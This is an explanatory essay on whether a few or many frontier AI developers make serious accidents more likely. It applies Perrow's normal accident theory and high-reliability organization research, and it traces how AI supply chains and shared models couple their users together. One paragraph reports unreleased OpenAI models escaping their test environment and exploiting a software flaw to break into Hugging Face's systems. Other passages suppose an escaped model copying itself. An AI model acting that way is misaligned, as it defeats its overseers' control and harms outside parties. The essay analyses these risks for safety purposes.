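# Is a consolidated frontier AI sector more or less accident-prone than a fragmented one?

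## What is being compared: market structure, accidents and catastrophes

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Frontier developers are the companies and projects that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It is an open question whether serious accidents with these models become more likely, or larger, when only a few developers build and supply them, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides. A company that fears losing to competitors has a reason to cut its testing short, so more competition may lead to more haste. But if most banks and hospitals use the same model, a hidden flaw in it can reach all of them at once, and this dependence may increase when there are fewer developers. Both concerns can be right because they involve different parts of the industry and different kinds of accident.

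### How a frontier model reaches its users

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make a general-purpose model. They collect and clean training data, then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model for particular uses. They then combine it with other components, such as a chat window, web access and filters against harmful content, to make an AI system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system.

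A company may keep such a system for its own staff or open it to outsiders. Many outsiders reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one firm's software send requests to another firm's model. A company that supplies this access is a provider, and most frontier developers are also providers. A product, service or internal process that runs on a provider's model is a downstream deployment.

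When a shopper types a complaint into a retailer's chatbot, the chatbot (the downstream deployment) sends it to a provider, whose model runs in a data centre that may belong to a separate cloud company. The data centre's chips may be designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides this supply chain into five layers: computing hardware, infrastructure such as data centres and cloud services, data and data tools, models, and applications. In *The geography of AI firms*, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) counted 1,246 AI producers worth more than $500 million each, in 32 economies.

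Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon work in most or all of the five layers, while TSMC and ASML work only in hardware. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the industry as a network, in which one organisation is upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work. The same organisation can be upstream in one relationship and downstream in another. In one link the paper records, ByteDance gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. A customer who bought from both OpenAI and Microsoft might thus be getting the same model from each.

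A sector can be concentrated at one layer and fragmented at another. Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500; US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the index at about 1,150 for the use of frontier models and 10,000 for the machines that print leading-edge chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A retailer could choose among a dozen model providers and still depend indirectly on ASML.

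Even at the model layer, measured concentration depends on which usage or market-share data are used. Akimitsu's usage figure comes from a single platform that routes requests to many models, and Chinese open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) account for about two-thirds of its traffic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%. Even if the three firms split that share equally, the market would score above 2,100. The frontier sector may therefore be concentrated for corporate customers but not for hobbyists.

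### What "fewer firms" can mean

A consolidated sector has few independent firms developing frontier models and supplying deployments, while a fragmented sector has many. No set number of firms separates the two. Independence matters because two laboratories under one parent company can share managers, security practices and mistakes. Consolidation also combines three changes that can happen separately.

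One form of consolidation is a fall in the number of developers racing to the frontier. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a well-known model of such a race by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues. Each competitor picks a level of safety between 0 and 1, which represents how likely it is to avoid disaster. Safety slows development, so each firm has a reason to reduce it, and each firm that does so gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Only those trying to reach the frontier first count as racers, so a merger of two frontier developers would reduce the number, but a merger of two chatbot retailers would not. It also matters whether the racers are companies or countries. Akimitsu finds model development fragmented by firm but highly concentrated by country, with the United States and China accounting for almost all of it.

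Consolidation can also mean that each deployment relies on fewer suppliers. A bank that screens payments with one provider's model stops screening when that provider goes down, unless it has a substitute ready. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with British rules for keeping financial firms running through disruptions, warns that a failure in a widely used model simultaneously affects every firm that relies on it, and that no single firm can fully see how much its back-up plan overlaps with everyone else's. The number of developers is a poor measure of this risk, because every bank could sign with the same developer even if there were fifty, or keep contracts with all three if there were only three.

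The remaining change is a fall in the number of distinct designs. When many users rely on one system, or on systems so alike that they share weaknesses, the result is called a monoculture, a term from farming, where a single blight can destroy a field planted with one crop. One supplier need not mean one design, however. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the farming analogy is too hasty. They point out that a single supplier could combine several different algorithms into an "ensemble" that could do at least as well as the separate algorithms did, and often better.

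Having many suppliers does not guarantee many designs. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) traces correlated failures in simulated financial markets mainly to assumptions that the models share, and finds that adding models from more providers did not address that cause. In the real industry, models could plausibly become alike through distillation, which Bengio and colleagues describe as training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If many developers distilled from the same teacher, their models might share blind spots.

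The number of firms in a market can be looked up, but the number of designs depends partly on who is counting and how. Researchers usually look for correlated errors, meaning errors that different models make on the same inputs more often than chance would produce. The result depends on how they define chance, because many models will miss a hard question without having copied anything from one another. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that estimates of monoculture can virtually disappear when the analyst changes the baseline for independence or the set of models and questions.

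### Accidents, catastrophes, and the difference between rate and size

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, grades AI harms by severity in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). The paper defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health or rights, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment. A serious incident involves a death or comparably grave harm. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. The paper classes near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, as hazards rather than incidents.

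An accident is a harmful event that nobody responsible for the system intended. The OECD's term "incident" is broader because it also covers deliberate misuse. A fraudster who clones a voice to empty someone's bank account causes an incident but not an accident, because the fraudster intends the harm. The comparison includes misuse only where an accident makes it possible. If a developer leaves a model's parameters on an unprotected server and criminals take them, the lapse is an accident even though the later harm is deliberate.

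In July 2026, according to press reports that Cen and colleagues collected, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of the closed environment in which the company was testing them. They found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models acted on their own, so this was an accident in the sense above, though to Hugging Face it must have looked like a deliberate attack. It also began before any customer had the models, so counting suppliers per deployment would have given no indication of the danger.

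A catastrophe is an accident large enough to overwhelm a whole society's ability to cope. The OECD's "disaster" is the nearest official term, but it also covers localised events. Most writing on AI catastrophe is about national or worldwide harm, far beyond the scale of the Hugging Face break-in.

The frequency and severity of accidents can change independently. Perset and Aranda define risk as a function of both probability and severity, and give the example of a chemical plant, where an explosion is a greater risk if the plant stands in a densely populated area. The location affects how much harm an explosion would do, but not how likely it is. Consolidation could make AI accidents less frequent but more severe. A big provider can afford more testing and sees more of what goes wrong in use, so it might let fewer flaws through, but each remaining flaw could harm more customers.

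Insurers care about this difference because they can absorb a steady flow of claims far more easily than many claims at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a flaw accidentally introduced at one large provider could spread quickly to every application built on its API. The damage may be uneven, because a provider usually offers several models, some light and fast, others slower and better at reasoning. Still, a regulator who counted only incidents might miss the growth in insurers' exposure in a year with few incidents.

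### Three ways that failures add up

Accidents at different firms can combine in different ways. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* notes, in a summary of research on collective action in AI, that good outcomes may depend on the efforts of a single actor or of some combination of actors. Bad outcomes may likewise depend on one actor or a combination.

Sometimes total harm is the sum of the damage from separate accidents, as with kitchen fires in a city. Much everyday AI harm, such as a deleted database at one company or bad medical advice at another, adds up the same way. If the amount of use stays the same and every developer is equally careful, dividing the work among more developers does not change the expected total harm. The number of firms matters only if it changes how careful they are or how well they learn from one another's mistakes.

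A weakest-link catastrophe is one that a failure at any single developer is enough to cause, however careful the others are. An example might be a model that escapes its developer's control and does irreversible damage before others can respond. Each additional developer adds another possible point of failure, which counts against fragmentation. However, a single developer with poor safeguards could still cause such a catastrophe.

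A threshold catastrophe happens only if a large share of deployments fails at the same time. Society could probably cope if one firm's AI system for handling payments or deliveries failed, because others could cover for it, but it might not cope if most such systems failed at once. Fragmentation therefore seems to protect against this kind of catastrophe, provided that the models fail independently. If models from different firms share a weakness, they could still fail together.

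So the same merger could leave the sum of ordinary harms unchanged while making a weakest-link catastrophe less likely and a threshold catastrophe more likely. Much of the disagreement about consolidation may come from people picturing different disasters. The categories also are not sharply separated. For example, an escaped model is a weakest-link danger only if nobody can contain it, and other developers' defensive systems might be able to.

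### Two traditions, and a test that nobody can run

Long before frontier AI, social scientists argued about whether organisations can run dangerous technology safely. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, arguing that some systems will produce serious accidents however careful their operators are. He blamed the combination of interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance spreads fast and there is little slack to stop it.

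In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began research on high-reliability organizations by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electric power operations that had far fewer serious accidents than their hazards would suggest. They credited constant training, redundancy (more people or components than the job needs) and a culture in which the person closest to a problem can act on it, whatever their rank.

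Neither tradition had AI companies to study, and a direct test for AI is not possible. It would require counting catastrophes across many AI sectors, some consolidated and some fragmented, but there is only one AI sector and it has no record of catastrophes. Comparing the sector with its own past does not help much either, because the number of developers, the power of the models and the number of users have all changed together. Evidence is also limited because, as Bengio and colleagues note, the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed and safeguarded, least of all those that companies use only internally.

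The available evidence is therefore indirect. Probability models describe how failures combine, and economic models describe how rivals trade safety for speed, but both depend on their assumptions. Nuclear power, banking and software have real accident statistics, but these technologies differ from AI in important ways. Researchers can ask many AI models the same questions and count the errors they share, but a shared wrong answer on a test is very different from a shared breakdown in the world. Logs of AI outages and incidents come from the right industry but cover only small events, and a market structure that produces fewer small accidents may not produce fewer large ones. Expert argument has to fill many of the remaining gaps, including the most important one for the comparison, which is whether the worst accidents would be of the weakest-link or the threshold kind.

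## Normal accident theory on coupling, complexity and centralization

Normal accident theory grew out of one case, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) calls such accidents normal because they follow from the system's characteristics, not because they happen often.

Perrow mainly studied single hazardous systems, such as a reactor or a ship, rather than the number of firms in an industry. His comparison of air transport with shipping and his later book on breaking up large concentrations of danger are more relevant to consolidation. Both build on the ideas he drew from Three Mile Island.

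### Three Mile Island

The reactor had two separate water loops. One carried heat away from the radioactive core, and the other used that heat to make steam to drive a turbine. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the turbine's loop stopped. Emergency pumps started automatically, but workers had left valves closed after maintenance, which blocked the water. The core's loop grew hotter, and its pressure rose until a relief valve opened to let some coolant out. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only the signal sent to the valve.

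Coolant kept escaping for more than two hours. Emergency pumps forced in fresh water, but pockets of steam made the water level look high, so the operators cut the flow back, as they had been trained to. More than half of the core melted. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, that all of it could have melted without the insight of someone who had just arrived. He counts four failures, of which three had happened before and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any of them separately, but not all four interacting.

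A presidential commission put most of the blame on the operators. Perrow disagreed, because the designers themselves had not foreseen that steam could cause false instrument readings. According to a 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, he also doubted that more automatic safety devices would have solved the problem, since engineers can design them only for emergencies they anticipate.

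Three Mile Island was what Perrow calls a system accident, in which several failures interact in ways nobody expected. Far more often, something breaks or someone makes a mistake, and the consequences are predictable. He puts most of the famous disasters of the 1980s in this second category, including the Bhopal chemical leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In each case, he says, people made large and avoidable mistakes. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) go further in *Unsafe at any AUC*, which applies accident research to AI. They argue that people knew beforehand of the hazards behind catastrophes such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and did not act, and that it is a misconception to blame unforeseeable interactions. If a large AI accident followed this pattern, a developer's incentives to act on warnings would matter more than the structure of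 its technology.

Bhopal also made Perrow think harder about the size of accidents. The leak killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, yet hundreds of plants with similar potential had operated for decades without such a disaster. The US government later counted 17 domestic releases over 20 years that could have been as bad, but were not because of circumstances such as the wind direction or how few people lived nearby. A catastrophe needs many unlucky conditions at once, so a long run without one is weak evidence that a system is safe.

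This reasoning makes the theory hard to refute. According to the review of *Normal Accidents*, when critics asked why there had been so few accidents like Three Mile Island, Perrow answered that there had not yet been time for them. He could give that answer after any number of safe years. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites a related objection by Shrivastava and colleagues, that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the accident would take longer to happen than the system will last. To be useful for AI policy, the theory would have to predict which systems fail sooner.

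### The table of complexity and coupling

Perrow's prediction depends on two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. His example of an unexpected interaction is the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans. The gash happened to be beside the pump room, so oil seeped in, warmed up, flowed faster and leaked past a shaft into the engine room, where it turned to gas and exploded. The cargo tank and the engine room interacted because they were close together, although nobody had designed a connection between them.

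Closeness between components is one of several features that make a system complex in Perrow's sense. Others are components that serve several functions, feedback loops, controls that affect one another and instruments that give only indirect information. A system is tightly coupled if its processes cannot be delayed, its steps must come in a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal and little slack is available. When something fails in a loosely coupled system, people can often improvise a substitute, whereas in a tightly coupled one the designers must have provided it in advance.

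Perrow combines the two properties in a chart with four cells:

| | Mostly linear interactions | Many complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail and marine transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, mining, research and development firms |

A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can hold back the water once the wall gives way, but the failure is easy to understand. A university is complex, since students, courses and research affect one another in unplanned ways, but it can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision. On an assembly line, a broken machine affects the next station in an obvious way, and the line can stop. Only systems such as nuclear plants combine hidden interactions with too little time to work them out.

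Placing a real system in the chart takes much judgement, and Perrow was not consistent. In his encyclopedia article he lists marine transport and the air transport system among complex, tightly coupled systems, but the chart in the same article puts marine transport and airways on the linear side. Roberto (2007), in *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen*, describes a similar difficulty in Scott Snook's study of two US helicopters that American fighter jets shot down over Iraq in 1994. Snook could not decide whether the military operation was tightly or loosely coupled, and concluded that it had shifted between the two. People had drifted from the written procedures without much harm until they needed to coordinate closely.

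Air traffic control raises a more serious problem. Researchers on high-reliability organizations cited it as a dangerous system that stays safe, which seemed to count against Perrow's theory. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that it is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the airspace into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. This is a reasonable account of air traffic control, but if analysts look for loose coupling only after they know a system is safe, no safe system can contradict the theory.

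The choice of cases has the same weakness. Perrow criticises accident investigators for blaming whatever conditions they find at the site without checking whether plants without accidents had the same conditions. But he too worked mostly from accidents. A fair test would measure complexity and coupling first, then count accidents in every plant, safe or not. He cites one study along these lines, Wolf and Berniker (1999), which measured both properties in the petroleum industry and supported his theory. No comparable study exists for AI, so the chart is more useful as a list of things to look for than as a way to estimate risk.

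### Central control and local discretion

The chart led Perrow to a dilemma about who should make decisions. Tight coupling is an argument for central control. Trouble spreads quickly, the steps follow a fixed order, and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system, so they need to give orders that everyone follows immediately.

In a complex system, an accident may begin with several small failures that no manual describes. The operators close by are most likely to understand them, because they notice an odd noise or know that a certain gauge sticks. They therefore need the discretion to disregard the manual and the orders of distant managers.

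A nuclear plant is both tightly coupled and complex, so its operators need to obey procedures and use their own discretion at the same time. Improvising may upset another part of the plant, but following the manual may make an unfamiliar failure worse. Perrow saw the need for both but wrote that "we could not find a way to have both". He found that designers and managers of risky systems leaned towards central control in practice and neglected its drawbacks. High-reliability researchers are more hopeful and point to organizations that combine strict common rules with on-the-spot decisions.

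The dilemma concerns who has authority inside a system, not how many firms are in a market. A sole developer of frontier AI could let any engineer halt a release, while each developer in a sector of fifty could reserve that decision for its chief executive. A merger of laboratories would therefore not necessarily change who can stop a dangerous experiment.

Williams and Yampolskiy's summary makes the theory sound more applicable to market structure. They write that centralization lowers complexity but raises coupling, while decentralization does the reverse. Perrow argued that tight coupling creates a need for central control, not that central control creates tight coupling. Their version may still be right about AI supply. If a thousand businesses move from many models to one, there are fewer kinds of model to understand, but a fault in the remaining model affects more businesses. However,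 this effect comes from sharing a model, and would be much the same whether or not the provider's managers centralized decisions.

### How safety devices can add to the danger

Engineers usually make a dangerous system safer by adding alarms, backups and automatic shutdowns, but each of these is another part that can fail, give a false reading or interact with its surroundings. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted, as Dulac and colleagues recount.

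Perrow also describes false alarms at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. A device there continuously sent test messages to military command posts to confirm that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. When a 46-cent chip failed, the zero changed to other numbers, and bomber crews started their engines. A test meant to make the system more reliable had created a new way for it to fail. However, officers recognised the alarm as false within minutes because the satellites and radar, which were independent of the test device, showed no missiles, so the episode also supports having some redundancy.

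Safety devices can change behaviour too. According to the review of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow found that technical improvements in shipping "simply raised production pressures". A captain with better equipment might sail faster or in worse weather, and use up the extra margin of safety.

Dulac and colleagues accept much of this but think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered few engineering remedies besides redundancy. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify a system or separate its parts, and these measures need not add complexity. Lifeboats, for example, save lives regardless of why the ship sank.

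AI products increasingly contain safety devices, such as filters on what a model may write and second models that watch the first, and these could also interact badly. If a filter stopped an AI agent halfway through moving customer records between two databases, it might prevent one error but leave both databases incomplete. Williams and Yampolskiy make a related point about tools that explain an AI system's failures. A misleading explanation could be worse than a plain message that something had gone wrong, much as conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the confusion at Three Mile Island. A developer with more money can afford more monitors, but they won't necessarily make its system easier to understand.

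### Air transport and shipping

Perrow came closest to addressing market structure when he compared whole industries. He called air transport error-avoiding, because its institutions tend to catch and correct mistakes, and shipping error-inducing, because its institutions encourage them. Both industries employ skilled people and carry valuable cargo, so he looked to their incentives and organisation to explain the difference.

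Perrow wrote that airlines are "uniquely favored to support safety efforts" because their profits depend on safety. Passengers who fear a crash can choose another airline or stay home. *Normal Accidents* distinguishes four groups of victims: operators, users such as passengers, bystanders and future generations. A plane crash mainly kills crew and customers, whereas an oil spill mainly harms people on the coast who never did business with the shipowner and so cannot punish the owner by going elsewhere.

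The structure of the shipping industry makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. *Safety in shipping* (Hetherington, Flin and Mearns, 2006) lists Perrow's reasons for calling shipping error-inducing: the social organisation of crews, economic pressure, the structure of the industry, insurance and the difficulty of international regulation. About 50,000 merchant ships trade internationally, under the flags of more than 150 nations. Every ship must sail under a country's flag and follow that country's rules, so an owner who dislikes those rules may be able to choose another flag. *A Human Systems Perspective on Marine Navigation and Piloting*, a chapter in a US National Academies report, also finds that marine navigation "induces rather than reduces" the potential for human error, though it mainly criticises how crews share command and information on board.

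The Torrey Canyon disaster of 1967 shows how economic pressure can make a system more tightly coupled. The captain of this large tanker learned that if he missed high tide at a Welsh port, he would have to wait five days. To save about six hours, he took a short cut through the Scilly Isles at full speed. He met fishing boats and turned too late, partly because he had left the steering on automatic, and the ship spilled 100,000 tons of oil. Perrow observes that the pressure to arrive on time had reduced the slack and pushed the voyage towards the complex, tightly coupled cell of his chart. A race to release AI models could similarly cut the time between finding a problem and having to decide what to do about it.

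Insurance should make owners careful, because careless owners pay higher premiums. But Perrow describes a large reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers, which found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by preventing losses. It hired more traders, cut its property inspectors and accepted riskier customers. The public bore the cost of the extra fires and explosions. Perrow wanted companies to pay the full cost of their accidents, and he did not trust competition to make them do so. When American investors in genetic engineering argued that strict safety rules would let Japan win the market, he replied that the public would get the same benefits from Japanese products.

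Airlines also learned to share what they knew about hazards. In 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a map and an air traffic control message. Pilots at a rival airline, United, already knew of the hazard because United had an internal system for reporting near misses, which TWA lacked. An earlier government reporting scheme had failed because pilots and controllers did not support it. The authorities now tried again with NASA in charge, and gave people who reported their mistakes immunity in most cases. Perrow says the new system received more than 4,000 reports a year, and he wished shipping and nuclear power had one like it. Hetherington and colleagues found that in 2006 shipping still had no standard system for reporting accidents.

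Air transport suggests that an industry can be safe without having few parties. Its many competing airlines share a common system of traffic control, reporting and accident investigation. TWA and United did not have to merge for TWA's pilots to hear about the hazard. AI developers could likewise remain separate and share reports of near misses, although each would have to trust that its rivals and regulators would not use the reports against it. A merger would remove that obstacle but leave fewer outsiders able to notice the merged firm's mistakes.

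The comparison has also held up only in part. Perrow originally complained that the airlines' safety record had stopped improving, but in a later encyclopedia article he called commercial flying safer than being at home. Shipping has also become safer, although it remains fragmented. Hetherington and colleagues credit better ship design and navigation aids with reducing the frequency and severity of incidents, which is hard to reconcile with Perrow's claim that such improvements merely led crews to take more risks.

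Aircraft manufacturing, unlike running an airline, is highly concentrated, and it is a less reassuring example. Kroll and colleagues describe how commercial pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem in its 737 MAX 8. The company told regulators that a similar subsystem had worked well in a military aircraft, but it had not told pilots about important differences. After a series of fatal accidents, regulators grounded the entire fleet for well over a year. Many airlines flew the aircraft, so choosing between airlines gave passengers little protection. But concentration also made the remedy simple, because regulators had only one design to ground.

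Even a monopoly can be under pressure to hurry. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) compares two US government monopolies, NASA's space shuttle programme and air traffic control. Both were short of money and worked to tight schedules. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress that it would nearly pay for itself, and its budget assumed a launch rate it never reached. Engineers could delay a flight only with clear data showing a serious threat, and in 1986 Challenger broke apart after launch. Air traffic control stayed safe through severe staff shortages. One important difference is that aeroplanes were a standardised technology, while every shuttle flight was partly an experiment. Frontier AI has more in common with the shuttle, so a single AI developer might still take dangerous short cuts to satisfy a government or its investors.

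### Breaking up concentrations of danger

In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow argues that governments put too much effort into protecting dangerous targets and too little into making them smaller. He treats natural disasters, industrial accidents and terrorism together because the same concentrations make all three worse. If a city stores less chlorine, fewer people will die whether a flood, a careless worker or a bomb breaks the tank. He wants to spread out hazardous materials and populations in risky places. He also wants to reduce the economic power of the companies that control critical infrastructure, because powerful companies can resist regulation and many people depend on them at once. He extends the argument to computer systems, criticising the dominance of Microsoft's software.

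These proposals are easier to reconcile with his praise for air transport and its common institutions if size is separated from oversight. Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, recommends dividing a risky system into units with monitored links between them, even though this is inefficient. He also wants outside organisations to take part in accident investigations, so that a dense network of independent bodies "keeps the risky system honest". The units would be small but, unlike shipowners, could not choose their own rules. He had made a similar complaint about American nuclear plants, whose builders enlarged a compact navy reactor to an unsafe degree to save money.

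Perrow notes, however, that small dams built by companies and towns are more likely to fail than large ones, though most have little potential for catastrophe. One exception was a small industrial dam whose failure destroyed the community of Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, in 1972. Replacing one large dam with a hundred small ones might therefore mean more accidents but fewer catastrophes. A fragmented AI sector could have the same result if small developers were less able to afford testing and if the harm from each failure depended on how many customers the developer had.

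That second condition does not always hold for AI. A tank with half as much chlorine can poison fewer people, but a developer with half as many customers does not necessarily have a model half as dangerous. If an escaped model could copy itself to other computers, the damage would depend on its abilities and how quickly others could contain it. Perrow's case for breaking up concentrations is therefore strong for threshold catastrophes, which happen only if many deployments fail together, but weak for weakest-link catastrophes, which any one developer could cause.

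### Coupling between a model and its users

A widely used AI model has many of the features that Perrow associated with complexity. Kroll and colleagues warn that treating a large foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build products) as a single component hides the vast number of parts, inputs and human decisions that went into it. Its developers learn about it mostly indirectly, from tests and outputs. In a product, it may interact with search tools, filters and other companies' software. An AI office assistant that reads email and can also pay invoices connects two tasks that were once separate, so a misleading message could lead to a wrong payment.

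How tightly the model is coupled to its users depends more on how the provider and customers set it up. If a provider replaces the model behind its API, every customer who uses the default version gets the new one at about the same time. If the new model writes dates slightly differently, a hospital's booking software could fail to read its answers. AI agents can tighten the coupling further because they act quickly and without pause. One agent may order stock based on another's mistaken forecast before any employee has seen the forecast or the order.

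Providers and customers can loosen the coupling in several ways. In a staged release, the provider gives an update to a small share of users first and withdraws it if problems appear. With version pinning, a customer stays on one version of the model until it has tested the next. Companies can also make agents wait for a person's approval before deleting data or spending money. All of these add slack in Perrow's sense, but they have drawbacks. A provider that finds a dangerous flaw will want to repair it everywhere at once, but pinned customers may keep the flawed version for longer. Perrow acknowledged that immediate, centralised responses to failures have advantages, and a consolidated sector might be able to make such repairs faster.

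A second supplier offers a substitute if the first fails. But models respond differently to the same instructions, so a company needs to have tested its product with both before it can switch safely. A tightly coupled business must prepare this kind of backup in advance. Using a second supplier also adds software for switching between models, which can itself go wrong. Pinning a version, by contrast, does not help if the provider's data centre loses power, because the old and new versions may both run there.

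Perrow found some reason for optimism about such failures in the year 2000 computer problem. Many people had feared that computers unable to handle the new date would cause disasters around the world. Repairs beforehand prevented much of the trouble, but he noticed that the failures that did occur, such as those in cash machines and credit card systems, stayed isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, and that his theory suits single, "hard-wired" systems, which may have only loose connections with one another. A bank and a hospital are separate systems in this sense. If both come to depend on the same AI model, they become connected, perhaps without either knowing it. This is the most direct way consolidation could make a normal accident larger.

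Perrow classed research and development firms as complex but loosely coupled, presumably because researchers can postpone an experiment or try another method. A frontier AI developer has the same slack in its own research, at least until it feels it must beat a rival or lets AI agents run experiments around the clock. With more developers, there would be more firms that could lose this slack, and probably more pressure to give it up. But a single developer could also lose it by promising its investors or government a new model by a fixed date, much as NASA did with the shuttle.

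## High-reliability organizations and the dispute over redundancy

If Perrow was right, organisations that run complex, tightly coupled technology should eventually have a disaster. The Berkeley researchers noticed that some of these organisations were doing far better than his theory predicted. The group began with Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former US Marine attack pilot; Gene Rochlin, a physicist who had moved into international security; and Karlene Roberts, who studied behaviour in organisations. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, recounts that La Porte and Perrow had both served on the commission on Three Mile Island, and that the group's reading at first pointed to Perrow's conclusion. But most of that reading was about accidents, and the group wanted to know what people did when nothing went wrong.

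### Fieldwork on aircraft carriers

The group picked organisations that already had excellent records: the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, the power operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and flight operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the USS Enterprise and the USS Carl Vinson. It also studied the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the project opened with a one-day workshop aboard the Carl Vinson, where managers from all the organisations felt they faced the same challenges.

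Formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use because the researchers did not yet know enough to ask good questions, so they relied on observation. Over three years, three senior researchers followed the two carriers, going to sea for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the flight deck while another observed the bridge and a third learned from the tower how to launch and land aircraft. They typed up their notes every few hours when the pace allowed.

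*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes work on an aircraft carrier, which looks badly designed for safety. Planes take off and land on a short, moving runway crowded with fuel and live bombs, and many of the crew are about 20 and new to the work. Almost the whole crew changes every 40 months. No manual explains how all the tasks fit together, and probably nobody in the Navy knows all the tasks. Chief petty officers, the long-serving enlisted specialists, carry much of the knowledge from ship to ship, and nearly everyone on board is learning one job while teaching another. The researchers came to think the turnover helped, because newcomers kept questioning routines that a settled crew would have stopped noticing.

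They also found redundancy everywhere. The ships had spare radar antennas and computers, units normally worked below capacity so that they could take over one another's tasks, and many officers could do other jobs. The researchers were most interested in how people checked one another's decisions. When an aircraft lands on a carrier, its tailhook catches one of the cables stretched across the deck, and an engine below deck brakes that cable. The crew must set all four engines, one for each cable, for every landing because the aircraft may catch any of the cables. An engine set for too heavy an aircraft can pull off the tailhook, and one set for too light an aircraft can let it roll off the deck into the sea. Separate teams set the engines by hand in different compartments, so a single error could affect all four only if it came from the tower, where other people checked the settings. As many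 as a dozen people around the ship might also be listening in.

By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the Enterprise. These landings required about a million engine settings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Experienced crew members guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors of this kind in 20 years. But the Navy did not record mistakes that someone corrected in time, so the researchers could not say how often the cross-checks had prevented an accident.

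The system's safety also depended on having enough time. On one carrier, the Navy had cut the training period before deployment by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea, and the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment.

### Authority that moves with the tempo

Perrow thought that tight coupling required central control and complexity required local discretion, and that no organisation could have both. The Berkeley group answered that authority can shift within an organisation. Decisions follow the hierarchy in routine work, but in an emergency, or when the tempo rises, they go to whoever has the relevant knowledge, regardless of rank. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a flight deck has a duty to halt operations if they see danger, without asking first. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they will not punish the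 sailor for being wrong.

Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, explains why the researchers saw no contradiction in this. The organization centralizes the premises of decisions through shared rules and training but leaves many of the decisions to people on the spot. Sailors can act without orders because they have all learned what counts as a danger.

This works best where there is a safe action that anyone can take. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the only decision a junior sailor may make is to stop a landing. The aircraft flies on through nearly empty sky, so an unnecessary stop does little harm. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and this has caused near misses. Neither the pilot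 nor a single controller can see enough to rule out a collision, so someone has to redesign the runways or the procedures.

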